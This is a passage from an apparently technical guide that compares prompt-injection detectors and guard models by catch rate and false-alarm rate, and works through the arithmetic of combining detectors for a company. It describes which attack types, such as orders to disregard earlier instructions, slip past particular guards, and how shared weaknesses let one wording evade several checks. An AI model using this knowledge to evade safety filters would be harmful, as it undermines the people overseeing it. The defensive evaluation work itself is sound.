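| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | about 45% | 80.4% | 100% |

Llama Guard 3-1B catches 42% of injections, less than half the rate of ProtectAI v2. Shire and Kim compare detectors only within groups, because a difference between a guard and an injection detector may come from their different thresholds. On the main test, however, thresholds don't explain Llama Guard's lower catch rate, because it also flags slightly more harmless texts than ProtectAI v2.

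Llama Guard raises fewer false alarms on unusual harmless texts. It flags 22.2% of the reformatted ones, about half as many as ProtectAI v2, while DeBERTa-PI flags all of them. Until an attack succeeds, a company whose tools return a lot of JSON might notice this difference more than the difference in how many attacks the detectors catch.

The 42% is also an average for one mix of attacks. Orders to disregard earlier instructions make up 29% of the injections in the main collection, and attempts to redirect the model with a made-up context make up another 24%. On a separate set of attacks worded for medicine, law, finance and code, Llama Guard's F1 was 0.79, so it must have caught at least 66%. Prompt Guard 2, whose detection rate on the main test was only five points lower, had an F1 of 0.19 on this set and can't have caught more than about 21%. A company that chose between the two on the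 main test alone could easily pick the wrong one for a legal or medical assistant.

A company that uses a guard model on live traffic should choose a different grader for its test suite. Suppose the guard misses 30% of forbidden replies. If the same model, with the same settings, then grades what got through, it will probably pass those replies again, and the suite will report almost no failures.

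### Combining specialised detectors

Instead of one broad guard, a company can run several specialised detectors and flag a text if any of them does. This increases false alarms. Suppose four detectors each flag 2% of harmless texts. If they always flag the same texts, the set flags 2%. If they never do, it flags 8%. If their errors are independent, it flags

1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 7.8%

To guarantee that the detectors together flag no more than 2%, however much their flags overlap, the company would have to limit each one to 0.5%. This would require higher thresholds, so the detectors would miss more attacks.

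Combining detectors improves detection more when they miss different attacks. If four detectors each caught 60% of attacks and their misses were independent, together they would catch 97%. If instead there were 30% of attacks that none of the four could recognise, each could still catch 60% of all attacks, but together they could catch at most 70%. Detectors are likely to share weaknesses like this because many developers start from the same family of encoders and train on the same public datasets.

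In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim trained DistilBERT and the word-weight classifier on the same data and tested both on specialist subjects. The two detectors' separate rates are enough to calculate the lowest and highest possible rates for the pair.

| Texts flagged | DistilBERT | Word-weight classifier | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks about code | 43.5% | 91.6% | 91.6–100% |
| Harmless code | 2.9% | 0.4% | 2.9–3.3% |
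| Legal attacks | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.2–100% |
| Harmless legal texts | 25.4% | 25.2% | 25.4–50.6% |

On code, adding the word-weight classifier to DistilBERT more than doubles the detection rate and adds at most 0.4 percentage points of false alarms. On legal texts, DistilBERT alone misses few attacks, so the same addition raises the detection rate by at most 0.8 points, and it could nearly double the false alarms. The legal figure for DistilBERT varied widely across five training runs, so the exact range is uncertain.

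Hand-written rules that raise no false alarms on one test can raise many on another. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), which compares the screening tools LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, reports no false positives from a scanner based on such rules. Shire and Kim's rules also raised no false alarms on the main test, where they caught 3.5% of attacks, but they flagged 337 of the 1,472 harmless stress texts (22.9%). Adding them to ProtectAI v2 would raise its detection rate from 85.8% to at most 89.3%, and the share of stress texts flagged from 21.6% to between 22.9% and 44.5%.

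A set of detectors also raises at least as many false alarms as the member that raises the most. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* found that Vigil's classifier raised far fewer false alarms than LLM Guard's and, with a threshold of 0.98, caught about as many attacks. Adding LLM Guard to Vigil would catch the attacks that Vigil missed and LLM Guard caught, but it would also add all of LLM Guard's false alarms.

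The company could reduce false alarms by flagging a text only when two detectors agree. If each detector flags 2% of harmless texts and 60% of attacks, independently of the other in both cases, the pair flags 0.04% of harmless texts but catches 36% of attacks. This would make sense only if the company had a more sensitive check later.

### Specialised or broad

Specialised detectors have the better record on injections, and a company can place each one where the relevant evidence is. An injection detector can read tool outputs before the model does, while a groundedness checker compares the finished answer with the refund policy. Each can also have its own threshold and trigger its own action, so the software might drop a suspicious email but send an unsupported answer back to the model for correction.

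A broad guard is simpler to run because it has one model to update and one set of definitions. It may also cover kinds of harm that nobody thought to buy a detector for, which is why Mariaccia and colleagues argue for treating misuse detection as one general task. But a wording that evades the guard may get past several of its categories at once. Specialised detectors avoid this only if they fail on different texts.

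The broadband company has reason to use both an injection detector and a guard model. Its support mailbox needs the detector because the broad guards in these tests miss most injections in emails or similar content. The company also needs the guard model to catch requests for harmful content, because an injection detector such as ProtectAI v2 may catch none of them.

The company can use its own test suite to decide whether to add a second detector for the same risk, by counting the attacks that only the new detector catches and the harmless texts that only it flags. Suppose the new detector catches 15 more of 500 attacks and flags 100 more of 5,000 harmless messages. Adding it would raise the detection rate by three percentage points and the false-alarm rate by two. If one live message in 1,000 is an attack, the company would block about 670 more harmless messages for each extra attack it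 caught.
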